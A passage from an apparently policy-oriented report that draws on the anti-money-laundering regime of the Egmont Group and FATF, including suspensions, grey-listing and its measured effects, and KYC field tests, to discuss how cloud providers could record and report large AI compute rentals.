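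Colombia remained a member of Egmont, but for two years its FIU, the UIAF, could not use the secure web to request or share information. It used other contacts instead. The UIAF's *Informe de gestión 2026* (2026), which covers the first half of that year, lists three working meetings with the FBI about particular cases. Staff also met at the Cuban embassy about a request from Cuba's FIU. Such meetings, held with one country at a time, are a poor substitute for a network of more than 170 FIUs.

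Colombia regained access to the Egmont Group's data exchange in October 2026, after completing an action plan on data protection and confidentiality, according to Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026). The country's FIU credited its own stronger confidentiality protocols and the new government's commitment to international standards, in a statement quoted in Noticias RCN's *Colombia vuelve a la red contra lavado de activos* (2026).

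The old leadership had also claimed credit. The FIU's July report, issued under a director whom Petro had appointed, already listed compliance with the action plan among its achievements. That director lost the post in August, after Petro had left office, according to El País' *Declaran insubsistente a Wilmar Mejía, director de la UIAF* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the new procedures reassured other members and how much the change of people did. The July report also shows that none of the FIU's 123 posts had civil-service career protection, which could make its staff vulnerable to pressure from a later government as well.

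### A leak stays leaked

Suspension can penalize a country for a leak, but it cannot undo the leak. Before Egmont cut off Colombia, a national television audience had heard what was in the Israeli document. Nigeria's partners likewise could not take back information that people outside its FIU had already seen.

The penalty therefore has to deter officials by making them consider the access they would lose. It may do little to deter a president who wants to make a political point, because most of the harm falls on investigators and on whoever governs next. Security analysts quoted by ABC News said that Colombia's suspension weakened its ability to detect drug traffickers' transactions. The suspension also harmed other countries, whose FIUs could no longer use the secure web to ask Colombia's FIU about the same traffickers.

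Suspending a member also harms the others, which may influence whom Egmont suspends. In September 2020 journalists published the "FinCEN Files", based on suspicious activity reports unlawfully leaked from the American FIU. The Egmont Group (2020) declined to discuss the contents in a statement that stressed the importance of reporting by banks. It did not suspend the American FIU. This leak differed from the earlier case because banks had filed the reports with the American FIU itself, and no head of state had read them out. Still, few members could do without their American partner. Members of a compute network would be similarly tempted to be lenient with whichever country hosted most of the chips.

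A government could not recall compute records once they reached a developer's competitor, so it would be wise to assume that anything it sent abroad might eventually reach one. For example, it could confirm that a customer had passed a threshold but withhold the monthly usage figures until a requester gave a good reason for needing them.

### Russia's suspension over the war in Ukraine

Russia's case was different because Egmont did not publicly accuse the country's FIU, Rosfinmonitoring, of leaking anything. The heads of FIUs first acted on 13 December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They barred Rosfinmonitoring from hosting meetings, attending them in person and holding any leadership or advisory position. They also ended or postponed its in-kind contributions, and postponed its payments to the group until the crisis was over.

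The Egmont Group (2022) explained that the war had damaged both Ukraine's FIU and the trust among members. It also wanted to protect its reputation and its relations with partners and donors, and to keep its practices in line with financial sanctions.

These measures left Rosfinmonitoring connected to the secure web, but on 18 October 2023 the heads suspended its membership, which ended its access. The Egmont Group (2023) said the main reason was that trust had been "severely eroded" by the position Rosfinmonitoring had taken on its government's actions and the way it had chosen to communicate.

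According to two anonymous sources in an article that Comsure reproduces, Rosfinmonitoring made its case at a three-hour online meeting, where more than 20 other FIUs opposed its suspension. Egmont nevertheless treated the outcome as a consensus. Under its charter, members reach consensus once they have given due consideration to "any formal and substantiated objection", and the chair judges whether an objection is substantiated or has been answered. The chair at the time, Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz of Poland's FIU, found that the objections did not prevent a consensus.

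The rule is meant to stop a single member from blocking everyone else. When more than 20 of some 170 members objected, it gave one official a great deal of power over a very political question.

Rosfinmonitoring replied that the suspension was political, had no legal basis and violated Egmont's own charter. Its head, Yury Chikhanchin, told President Vladimir Putin that only criminals would benefit. In *Suspending Russia's Egmont membership only helps criminal underbelly*, the Russian state news agency TASS reported him as saying that the FIU had been working with more than 50 countries and had almost 700 financial investigations and about 230 criminal cases under way.

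Those are Russia's own figures, but the argument has some merit, since foreign investigators also lose a source of information. But several FIUs in the EU had already stopped sharing with Russia after the invasion, and only a handful of EU FIUs still did so through Egmont. An FIU with information on a Ukrainian company's accounts also had good reason to worry about who in Moscow would read it.

That worry alone did not require a suspension, because any member could already refuse a request if it thought the requesting FIU could not protect the information. Suspending Russia's FIU went beyond protecting data and expressed a judgment about the conduct of the FIU and the Russian state, which is hard to reconcile with Egmont's description of itself as apolitical. Egmont could answer that members will not use a network they no longer trust, whatever the reason they lost trust in it.

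Egmont suspended Russia's membership eight months after FATF did. It set no end date, saying the suspension would last as long as the group's interests required. Chikhanchin said Russia was looking for other channels. There is no public sign that members have lifted the suspension, although its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

The founders of a compute network would need to decide beforehand whether a country could be suspended for something its government did outside the network. If it could, a government that expected to quarrel with the others might be reluctant to depend on the network. Without a rule allowing suspension, members that distrusted a government would have to turn down its requests one at a time.

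### People who do not know that their data has travelled

These disputes involve only officials. The customers whose records cross the border usually know nothing about the exchange, which Lagerwaard objects to in the University of Amsterdam's summary. Payment records can show what people buy, where they have been and which political or religious organisations they support. Lagerwaard accepts that an FIU has reason not to warn a suspect, but sees the secrecy as a problem when the FIU declares the data suspicious and passes it to partners worldwide. Those partners may include governments with worrying human-rights records, and Lagerwaard cites Egypt, Belarus, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela as examples among Egmont members. An official of Saudi Arabia's FIU joined the board of the Egmont Secure Web in 2025.

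In March 2021 the Egmont Group's chair, Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, published a statement acknowledging allegations that financial intelligence units (FIUs) had used their powers to restrict or coerce civil society groups and critics of their governments. ACAMS Today, a magazine for people who work against financial crime, called the statement an unprecedented rebuke. Egmont named no countries, and the allegations concerned powers that FIUs hold under national law. They do not show that an FIU used information from abroad against a critic, but an FIU willing to misuse domestic reports might well misuse foreign ones.

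Egmont's first safeguard is to require the sender's prior consent, which the sender can refuse for reasons that include a person's legitimate interests. Egmont also treats misuse against government opponents as a possible sign that a financial intelligence unit is not independent, and a lack of independence can lead to suspension.

These safeguards depend heavily on the FIU that shares the information noticing that something is wrong. Suppose another FIU asks it about the bank account of an exiled journalist. The request can describe a suspected fraud and give an account number, as it would for a real fraudster, and the analyst who receives it may never have heard of the journalist. The journalist could explain the danger but does not know about the request.

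Going to court may not help either. According to its 2026 report, the Colombian FIU had answered 26 *tutela* actions (a quick procedure for protecting constitutional rights) that year. It mainly argued that the law on intelligence secrecy prevents it from giving information even to the person concerned. In two further cases, people asked an administrative court for their data, and the FIU won both. The FIU has an internal committee that corrects and removes data, but people who can't see their files will have trouble pointing out mistakes.

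Lagerwaard also doubts that the results justify the intrusion. Banks and other businesses spend billions on reporting and employ tens of thousands of people to do it, while the proceeds of the investigations are unclear or modest. Some customers lose their bank accounts without finding out who was responsible. Egmont's Principles do not require countries to tell people that their information was exchanged, even after an investigation has closed, when telling them would let them complain without spoiling the case.

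There would be less reason to keep compute reports secret. A bank conceals its report because a launderer who hears of it can move the money. A compute provider would mostly report that a customer had passed a fixed threshold, and it could disclose this practice in the rental contract. The customer could then correct a mistake about its ownership, or object to a particular country receiving the report, before the information was shared. Secrecy would still be useful where a provider suspected a customer of splitting its rentals to stay below the threshold.

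## Peer review, blacklisting and uneven compliance

Egmont can suspend an FIU that leaks information, but it can do little about one that has no records to share. If nobody in Portugal had checked who owned the furniture company, Portugal's FIU would have had no name to send to Chile. Each government has to make its own banks and company agents do these checks, and FATF puts pressure on governments that don't.

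FATF operates without a treaty. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a briefing from an anti-corruption resource centre, reports the complaint that FATF has no founding convention to define its powers. Its 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards. These bodies can speak at FATF meetings, but only FATF members take part in the consensus that sets the standards.

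### How governments review each other

FATF's main tool is the mutual evaluation, in which officials from several countries examine another country's system. Even rival states accept these evaluations, and FATF has reviewed both the United States and China. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the process. FATF's secretariat sets the dates at least six months before the visit and usually picks a team of about five people, including specialists in law, finance and policing. The country sends the team its laws, data and other documents. The team then spends about ten working days there, or longer if the country is large or complicated, resolving questions the documents left open.

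At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the meeting where FATF's members discuss the report. In that time, outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the country can dispute its marks. FATF's members make the final decision. According to U4, they can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote, so a government that wants a better mark needs every other member to agree.

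The country gets two sets of ratings. The first, for technical compliance, covers how far its laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. The second, for effectiveness, covers how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, on a scale from high to low. Outcome 2 is international cooperation, and Outcome 6 is the use of financial intelligence.

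A country can earn a good mark for technical compliance as soon as it has a law in force that lets its FIU answer foreign requests. To do well on Outcome 2, which concerns effectiveness, it would have to show that the FIU answers those requests in good time and that the answers help. A country whose FIU had excellent legal powers but too few analysts to handle the requests would do badly on effectiveness despite its good mark for technical compliance.

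Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist* about FATF, says FATF was one of the first international organisations to try to measure whether laws work. Experts still disagree about what an effective law looks like, and the evidence is often ambiguous. A country that convicts few money launderers may have little laundering, or its police may not look for it. FATF's fifth round of evaluations gives effectiveness more weight than earlier rounds did. Lagarda and Verastegui date the start of this round to late 2025, and it will take nearly six years.

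### From a bad report to a public list

FATF's International Co-operation Review Group reviews countries with poor evaluations. It also reviews countries that won't join a regional body, that hold up publication of their evaluation, or that a FATF member or regional body nominates over a specific risk. After a poor evaluation, a country has a year to fix the main problems. If it fails, FATF can name it on one of two public lists, which are updated every February, June and October.

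The grey list is for cooperating countries, which have committed to fix their "strategic deficiencies" swiftly and within an agreed time, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters, in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, that FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October, but kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about the slow pace of its reforms.

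FATF's blacklist is much shorter than its increased monitoring list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) names the three countries on it as Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF cannot force other countries to act, but it calls on all of them to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can include restricting financial dealings with them. For Burma, it asks only for closer checks on customers and payments, and it asks countries not to hold up humanitarian aid.

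Poorer countries have reason to dislike the arrangement, because most FATF members are rich and countries with no vote on the rules still face penalties for breaking them. U4 reports complaints that the members force costly and unnecessary rules on small financial systems. Morse gives the example of a country like Fiji, which may have little financial crime and few officials to spare, yet has to adopt the same laws as everyone else. Defenders answer that standards set by an equal vote of all countries would probably be weaker, and they may be right.

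### What a listing does inside a bank

To the extent that grey-listing works, it works because banks fear their own regulators. Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. The listing itself does not forbid any transaction.

Regulators fine banks that fail to look closely at risky customers, and by Morse's figures these fines came to nearly $2 billion worldwide in 2021. The rules leave each bank to decide which customers are risky, and a customer's country is one of the easiest things to check. FATF's list is a simple guide to country risk from a respected source, and a bank can feed it straight into its risk model. A bank that later gets into trouble over a customer from a listed country will find it hard to claim it had no warning.

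According to Lagarda and Verastegui, many banks sort countries into risk categories in automated compliance software and update the categories on the day FATF announces its list. The change can lead a bank to ask customers more questions, flag smaller payments, or end a relationship. A clothing exporter in a newly listed country might wait an extra week for payment while the buyer's bank asks for invoices.

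The exporter's own bank has more to lose. A small bank usually relies on a correspondent bank, a larger foreign bank that holds an account for it and handles its payments in dollars or euros. If the correspondent closes the account because the business no longer covers the cost of checking the small bank, that bank's customers may have trouble sending or receiving money across borders.

Being listed by FATF gives a country's bankers a reason to lobby for stricter regulation, which they rarely do otherwise. Morse found that in many listed countries the banking association raised the alarm, because senior politicians had barely heard of FATF. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad pushed for new laws. Foreign banks' lending to the country had changed little when FATF first grey-listed it, but fell steeply once FATF threatened to move it to a worse category.

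FATF can't control how far banks go in response to a listing. Some Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now depend on a single regional one, and Vanuatu and Nauru each had a period when no bank would serve them. New rules on bank capital also contributed by making small markets less attractive. Most of the people who lose access to banking are not criminals. FATF has urged banks to judge customers individually rather than abandon whole countries, but a bank that makes little money from a poor country has little incentive to do so.

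### Listed countries changed their laws

Morse tested the effect of listing on laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had any such law in 2001. About 20 had a strong one in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. FATF began issuing its current lists in 2010, so the timing is consistent with listing having an effect.

Comparing listed and unlisted countries is more informative. In 2009, about a fifth of the countries that FATF never later listed already had a strong law, while none of those it later listed had one. Almost every listed country then adopted a strong law within 60 months, while an unlisted country had only about a 25% chance of doing so in that time. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries.

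FATF lists countries that have gaps in their laws and tells each one what to fix. Many of them would probably have made those fixes even if no bank had reacted. Morse's best evidence for the role of banks is that countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. Some countries also faced other pressure. FATF not only listed Turkey, which is a member, but also threatened to suspend its membership.

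The study makes a good case that listing a country leads it to change its laws. Its case is weaker on how much of that change came from market pressure, and it was not designed to show whether countries enforced the new laws.

### How much foreign money a listed country loses

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argued that banks and investors do pull back from grey-listed countries, and that this is visible in the figures for money crossing borders. In a sample of 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of them grey-listed, listing was associated with a fall of around 15% to 16% in money from foreign banks.

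The best-known estimate of grey-listing's effect comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They collected quarterly figures on all kinds of foreign capital for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 countries in the main analysis, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed at some point.

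The effect of a listing is hard to isolate because a country may lose foreign capital for many other reasons around the same time, such as a rise in American interest rates or a worse credit rating. Kida and Paetzold started with 37 such variables. Adding changes over time and combinations of variables gave them 2,842 candidates, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a method that penalises a model for complexity and so sets the weight of most variables to zero.

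They ran the variable selection twice, once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and once to find those that best predicted grey-listing. An ordinary regression then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for both sets. The grey-listing selection matters because a variable with only a modest influence on inflows can still distort the estimate if it is strongly correlated with listing.

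Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP on average around a grey-listing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, in which a foreign company buys or builds a business, was lower by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6%. These three figures don't add up to the total because each was estimated separately.

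The 7.6% estimate is a share of quarterly GDP, though people often quote it as a share of annual GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, it means about $1.9 billion less foreign capital per quarter. The estimate is an average over the period from three quarters before FATF's announcement to three quarters after it, since investors may anticipate a listing or take time to react.

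The figure calls for caution, partly because only about 0.7% of the observations were grey-listings. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the period to one quarter either side of the announcement, the estimate fell to 4.8%, and when they widened it to four quarters, it rose to 8.2%. A wider period captures more of the slow reactions, but also more of the effects of the country's other problems. Their graphs also show that inflows recovered after the initial drop, and that residents sent less money abroad at the time of listing, which offset part of the loss.

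More recently, Lagarda and Verastegui estimated a smaller effect, using similar methods with data up to 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the earlier estimate. For the same $100 billion economy, that is roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter. They also tested for a sudden break at the date of publication, separate from any slow decline beforehand, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss when FATF took them off the list, perhaps because a bank has to spend money to reopen a correspondent account it has closed.

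The effect was also uneven, with inflows through banks falling by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and 0.9% in advanced ones. A penalty of this kind has the least effect on the countries with the largest financial centres. The figures cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved to cash couriers or cryptocurrency, which would work against FATF's aims.

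Others doubt that listing carries much of a financial penalty at all. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reported results that cast doubt on the market explanation. In later work, Case-Ruchala and Nance re-ran Morse's model, which had used only 656 observations because so much economic data was missing. When they dropped the variables with gaps, the sample grew to 2,680 and the effect of listing shrank almost to nothing. They also interviewed people in the compliance industry, who described banks working with dozens of competing lists and buying detailed information on individual customers, which makes a list of countries fairly crude by comparison.

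Their result does not rule out a real loss. With a method better suited to countries that join the list at different times, the estimate for bank lending was consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, which includes a fall of 15%. Grey-listing probably reduces foreign capital flows to a typical country, but by less than the IMF paper's figure suggests, and nobody knows the amount with much precision.

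Governments may respond more to the fear of an economic loss than to its actual size. Ministers who believe that a listing will hurt the economy will change the law to avoid one. But they only need to satisfy FATF's assessors, and the cheapest way to do that may be to pass the law and spend very little on enforcing it.

### Good laws, weaker practice

Countries' laws have improved. FATF's 2022 stocktaking found that countries met 76% of its technical requirements, up from 36% in 2012. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime.

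Practice lagged far behind the laws. In the same stocktaking, 52% of the 120 countries that FATF and its regional bodies had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were effective at it. Chile wanted this ownership information from Portugal in the invented case, and a compute reporting office would want it about a developer's subsidiaries.

Part of the explanation is how countries came to pass these laws. A report from the UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa, cited by U4, found that some governments rushed legislation through under the threat of penalties and later backed away from applying it. Some lacked the will, and others lacked money or trained staff. A parliament can copy a model law in a few months, but training bank supervisors, prosecutors and financial analysts takes years, and a poor country may need the same people for other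 work.

Richer regions have similar problems, so shortages of money and staff can't fully explain them. In 2026 the Egmont Group analysed evaluations of Outcome 2 (international cooperation) and Outcome 6 (financial intelligence) from Europe II, one of its two European regions. According to a notice from AMLP Forum, a network for anti-money-laundering professionals, the recurring weaknesses were suspicious transaction reports of varying quality, limited police use of information from FIUs, and too little capacity in some offices. Countries did better where their agencies worked closely together, where the FIU passed on information without waiting for a request, and where its computer systems were good.

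These domestic problems also affect exchange between states. If a bank has reported little more than "unusual activity", a foreign FIU that asks about the customer will not learn much. Police who ignore intelligence from their own FIU are unlikely to do much with a disclosure from abroad.

In September 2025, FATF, the Egmont Group, INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime published a joint handbook on working across borders, which Comsure summarises in *The 2025 Handbook on International Cooperation against Money Laundering* (2025). FATF's evaluations show that investigating, prosecuting and punishing money laundering is still one of the weakest areas worldwide. Formal legal requests are slow and complicated, and criminals exploit differences between legal systems.

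The handbook recommends beginning with informal contacts and using them to sharpen the formal request. It also recommends that FIUs analyse cases jointly, as those of Italy, Spain and the Netherlands did when they uncovered a €95 million laundering scheme. Finally, it says that a country's own agencies must coordinate with each other before they approach anyone abroad. This advice is still needed after three decades of international standards. A request from a country whose police and FIU don't talk to each other will probably be poor.

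### Thousands of emails to company-formation agents

Assessors learn about a country mainly from documents and from meetings with people who know they are assessors. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers instead.

Company-formation agents set up companies for other people. Most of these companies have ordinary purposes, but an agent can also supply a shell company, which does no real business and can hide the owner of a bank account. FATF's standards require countries to make these agents identify their customers. Researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their details confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries and recorded whether the agents asked for proof of identity.

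They varied the emails at random so that they could compare the answers. In the basic version the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions made the customer look riskier:

- one came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement;
- another came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities.

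Some emails mentioned the international rules on identification, or the legal penalties for breaking them. Others offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

In nearly half of the replies (48%), agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity document. Reminding agents of the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties, and offering extra money made them less likely to comply. Ignorance of the rules was therefore not the main problem, and more guidance would probably have achieved little.

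Surprisingly, agents in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Agents in developing countries also followed them more often than those in rich countries.

One plausible explanation is that tax havens faced more outside pressure than American states did. FATF and several rich governments had been threatening havens with blacklists since 2000, and many havens responded by licensing and inspecting their agents. At the time, American states generally let an agent form a company without finding out who would own it. FATF has never grey-listed the United States. The experiment can't prove that blacklists made the difference, because havens that make their living selling companies also have their own reasons to protect their reputations. But its results fit Morse's argument better than one might expect, because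 practice in the havens had changed along with the law.

The researchers did not actually buy the companies, so an agent who asked for no identification in a first reply might still have required a passport before completing the sale. Many agents never replied, and some of them may have found the customer suspicious. The results are also well over a decade old, and several countries have since tightened their rules.

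The pattern does not seem to be limited to company agents, which are a small business compared with banks. Nershi cites more recent field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were again among the worst. Leaks such as the Panama Papers, a huge set of files from a law firm that sold shell companies, show a similar pattern. Unlike experiments, however, leaks don't count the agents who complied.

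### What all the reporting achieves

Even where banks check their customers and file reports, the benefit is hard to measure. In *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), Europol found that European authorities investigated only around 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share unchanged since 2006. An earlier Europol survey covering 2010 to 2014 estimated that EU authorities froze or seized about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated about 1.1%.

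None of these numbers is a clean measure of reporting. Nobody knows the amount of criminal proceeds, so the 1.1% rests on a rough estimate. Police seize some assets without help from a bank's report. And a report that nobody follows up this year can still become useful later, as the old files on the mayor's accounts in the Philippines did. Still, if nine in ten reports lead nowhere for now, banks may be sending the wrong ones. Morse quotes an estimate that compliance costs financial institutions $31 billion to $32 billion in the United States and Canada alone.

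Defenders of the system answer that seizures are the wrong measure because they don't capture deterrence. If some criminals give up on using banks, or pay a professional a large cut of the money because they can't launder it themselves, the system has made crime less profitable even if nothing is seized.

The argument is reasonable but almost impossible to test, because nobody records when a launderer gives up. Terrorist attacks can be counted, and Morse found that they were fewer and less deadly in countries after they adopted strong laws on terrorist financing. Morse also points out that governments already worried about terrorism may pass such laws while taking many other measures, so the laws may not be the cause. There is no comparable data for money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their findings on capital flows are not evidence of less crime.

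Deterrence also depends on agents actually carrying out the checks. Launderers may give up laundering if they expect every agent to ask for a certified passport, but they have little reason to if they need to write to only a handful of agents to find one who will offer them a company without asking questions. The shell-company experiment is therefore evidence against the deterrence argument, at least for the countries where agents did not ask for identification.

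Success should be easier to measure for compute. Few customers can afford a very large training run, and most developers eventually publish or sell the models they train. When a model appears whose training must have exceeded the reporting threshold, the compute reporting office in the country where it was trained could check whether the provider had filed a report. Repeated gaps would be a clear sign that reporting was failing. A complete set of reports would be less conclusive, because a developer who wanted to hide a training run might also keep the model secret.

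### Sending test customers to compute providers

A developer can avoid a compute limit by using a single careless provider, if that provider has enough chips. If the provider records the name of a shell company without asking who controls it, the compute report will contain the same useless name, and the reporting office will spread the error to every country that receives a copy.

If a country passed a law requiring KYC checks on large compute customers, other governments would still know fairly little about whether anyone carried them out. FATF took more than twenty years to start grading effectiveness separately from laws. A compute network could grade effectiveness separately from the beginning, and could use the method of Findley, Nielson and Sharman.

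Testers working for the network might imitate a developer that splits its rentals, using three companies with the same hidden owner, each approaching a provider in a different country. They would then see which providers asked for the owner's name, which checked the answer, and which were ready to sign without doing either. They could also vary the story, as the researchers did, to see whether providers stopped asking when offered more than the market price.

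Most tests could stop before the contract to save money. A few would have to go further, because a salesperson who asks nothing in the first email may work for a company that checks thoroughly before it hands over any chips. There are far fewer large compute providers than company-formation agents, so the network could test every provider several times. But a provider with only a few customers of this size may look at any new one closely enough to recognise a test.

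Governments might not want foreign officials posing as customers on their territory, and some countries would need a new law to allow it. As a compromise, the national regulator could run the tests while reviewers from other members choose the providers, help write the cover stories and read all the replies. It is harder to decide what should happen to a country that fails, since AI has no obvious equivalent of the grey list. But even without a penalty, the results would show an office which foreign providers skipped the ownership check, and so which reports to trust. The testing ought to begin in the rich countries that host most of the chips, because their good laws would make it easiest to assume that their checks were good too.

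## What compute providers can record and what governments already require

Cloud providers collect most of what belongs in a compute record in the ordinary course of business, though finding out who really owns a customer takes extra work. A provider must know which chips a customer has reserved to avoid renting them twice, and it must know the length of the reservation to send a bill. Heim and colleagues base much of their case for involving providers on this overlap, since most of the information they want governments to be able to use is already collected by providers for billing, marketing and running their hardware.

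### What goes into a compute record

Suppose a company called Northfield Models (an invented name) rents 13,000 AI chips in an Irish data centre for 90 days. The provider could fill in these entries without opening any of Northfield's files:

| Entry | Where the provider gets it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | KYC check before the contract | Whether the named owner is a front for somebody else |
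| Payment | Invoices and bank transfers | Where the payer got the money |
| Number and type of chips | The reservation | Which chips worked on the same model |
| Duration | Chip-hours in the billing system | What the customer did from day to day |
| Utilisation | Load, power and network readings | What the calculations were for |

The payment entry covers information that banks already monitor. If a trading company in a third country paid Northfield's invoices, the provider's bank might find that odd and file a suspicious transaction report, even if no law on compute existed. But the bank would see only a large payment to a cloud company, while the provider, which would know the details of the chips, might never question who was paying.

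Utilisation is the least certain of these records. A customer that rents whole machines can often run them without the provider's monitoring software, so the provider must rely on cruder signs, such as how much power the machines draw.

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot verify from such readings what sort of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. This hardware keeps a customer's data encrypted even from the machine's owner, and can produce proof of which program ran on it. Northfield could then prove that it had run a test without showing anyone the model. In 2024 this still needed a good deal of research.

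### Telling training from inference

A government that limits training would want to know whether Northfield's 13,000 chips were training a model or running a finished one for users (inference), since the same chips can do either. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop ways to tell the two apart from basic technical data.

The differences come from how the chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips hold parts or copies of one model and exchange results after every step. They are all busy at once, day and night, for weeks, and traffic between them rises and falls at regular intervals. Saving periodic copies of the partly trained model also sends bursts of data to storage. Inference usually runs on many small groups of chips, each answering its own users. The groups exchange little data with each other, much more of the traffic goes out to the internet,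 and the load tends to drop when the users are asleep.

The distinction between training and inference was clearer a few years ago. Developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. Generating the attempts is inference, so a large part of the training run can look like ordinary service to users. A provider that counted only the chips showing the classic training pattern would undercount the compute used for training.

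A developer could also disguise a run, for example by adding fake traffic or interrupting the work at intervals. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. But disguise costs money. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Northfield's rental would cost about $56 million, so wasting a tenth of the chips' time would cost it more than $5 million. That might deter a company with investors to answer to, but probably not a government.

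A provider could ask Northfield to declare the rental's purpose in the contract and then check whether the readings fit, rather than classify every workload itself. If Northfield declared a customer-service chatbot but its chips ran at full load every night for two months, the provider would have reason to question Northfield and perhaps report it.

### Counting the operations

To turn billed chip-hours into the total that Egan and Heim wanted to use as a reporting threshold, a provider needs one formula:

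FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the most a single chip can do. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. Northfield's chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 40% of that on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

13,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider knows the number of chips and the time almost exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from the other two terms. The total would be 3 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 5 × 10²⁵ at 50%. A provider that could not measure utilisation could assume 100%, which gives 1.01 × 10²⁶. Northfield would then appear to have slightly exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ when it had used well under half of it.

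The 100% figure is still useful for ruling customers out. If a customer could not have passed the threshold even with its chips running at full capacity, the provider has nothing to report, so only customers whose maximum is above the threshold need a closer look. The provider must be careful about which utilisation figure it takes from its software, because many monitoring tools measure how much of the time a chip was busy, and a chip can be busy all day while doing less than half the operations it is capable of.

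A chip's peak speed depends on the number format the customer uses. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so the same chip-hours could represent about twice as many operations. Two providers that assumed different formats would report different totals for identical rentals.

Even an exact total measures a customer's chip use, whereas a legal limit would normally apply to a single model. Northfield might have spent its 4 × 10²⁵ operations on one model, or on a dozen smaller ones and a few failed experiments. It might also have started the run in another country, and then the Irish total would be too low. A compute report should therefore include the chip type, the chip-hours and the measured utilisation alongside the total, so that the office receiving it can recalculate the total when it learns more.

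### What different triggers miss

When banks report transactions they find suspicious, they can catch a small payment with an odd explanation, but they miss launderers whose business looks normal, and they depend on an employee noticing a problem and caring enough to report it. Reporting cash deposits above a threshold misses wire transfers and people who keep each deposit below the threshold.

A fixed size threshold for compute would share the weaknesses of the cash rule, and it would also become less effective over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, whereas ten thousand dollars in cash is about as useful to a criminal this year as last year. Egan and Heim therefore want governments to reassess the threshold regularly with the providers. Some models may also be dangerous with much less training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive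 order on AI set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a far lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider can't apply the lower threshold from its billing records, because it would need to know what kind of data the model was trained on.

In addition to a size threshold, Egan and Heim wanted providers to report customers that match "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government. This is closer to how banks report suspicious transactions, except that officials decide in advance what counts as suspicious. A profile might describe a company a few weeks old with no staff that orders thousands of chips, or a customer whose orders always fall just below the threshold.

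It makes sense to use both the size threshold and the profiles. The threshold would cover large, honest developers, who have no reason to look unusual. The profiles would at least give a provider grounds to report some of the people trying to stay under the threshold. Neither would catch a well-established company that quietly trained a dangerous model with modest compute.

The timing of a report also depends on the trigger. If a provider counts operations as they accumulate, it may not report Northfield until the last weeks of the run. It could instead estimate the total from Northfield's contract, which reserves 13,000 chips for 90 days, and report before the run starts. Cash reports don't provide this early warning, because a bank rarely knows about a deposit before the customer brings it in.

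### The American plan to identify cloud customers

When Egan and Heim published their proposal in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. US export controls restricted the sale of those chips to China, but a Chinese company that could not buy them could still rent them over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress that July would have banned such rentals.

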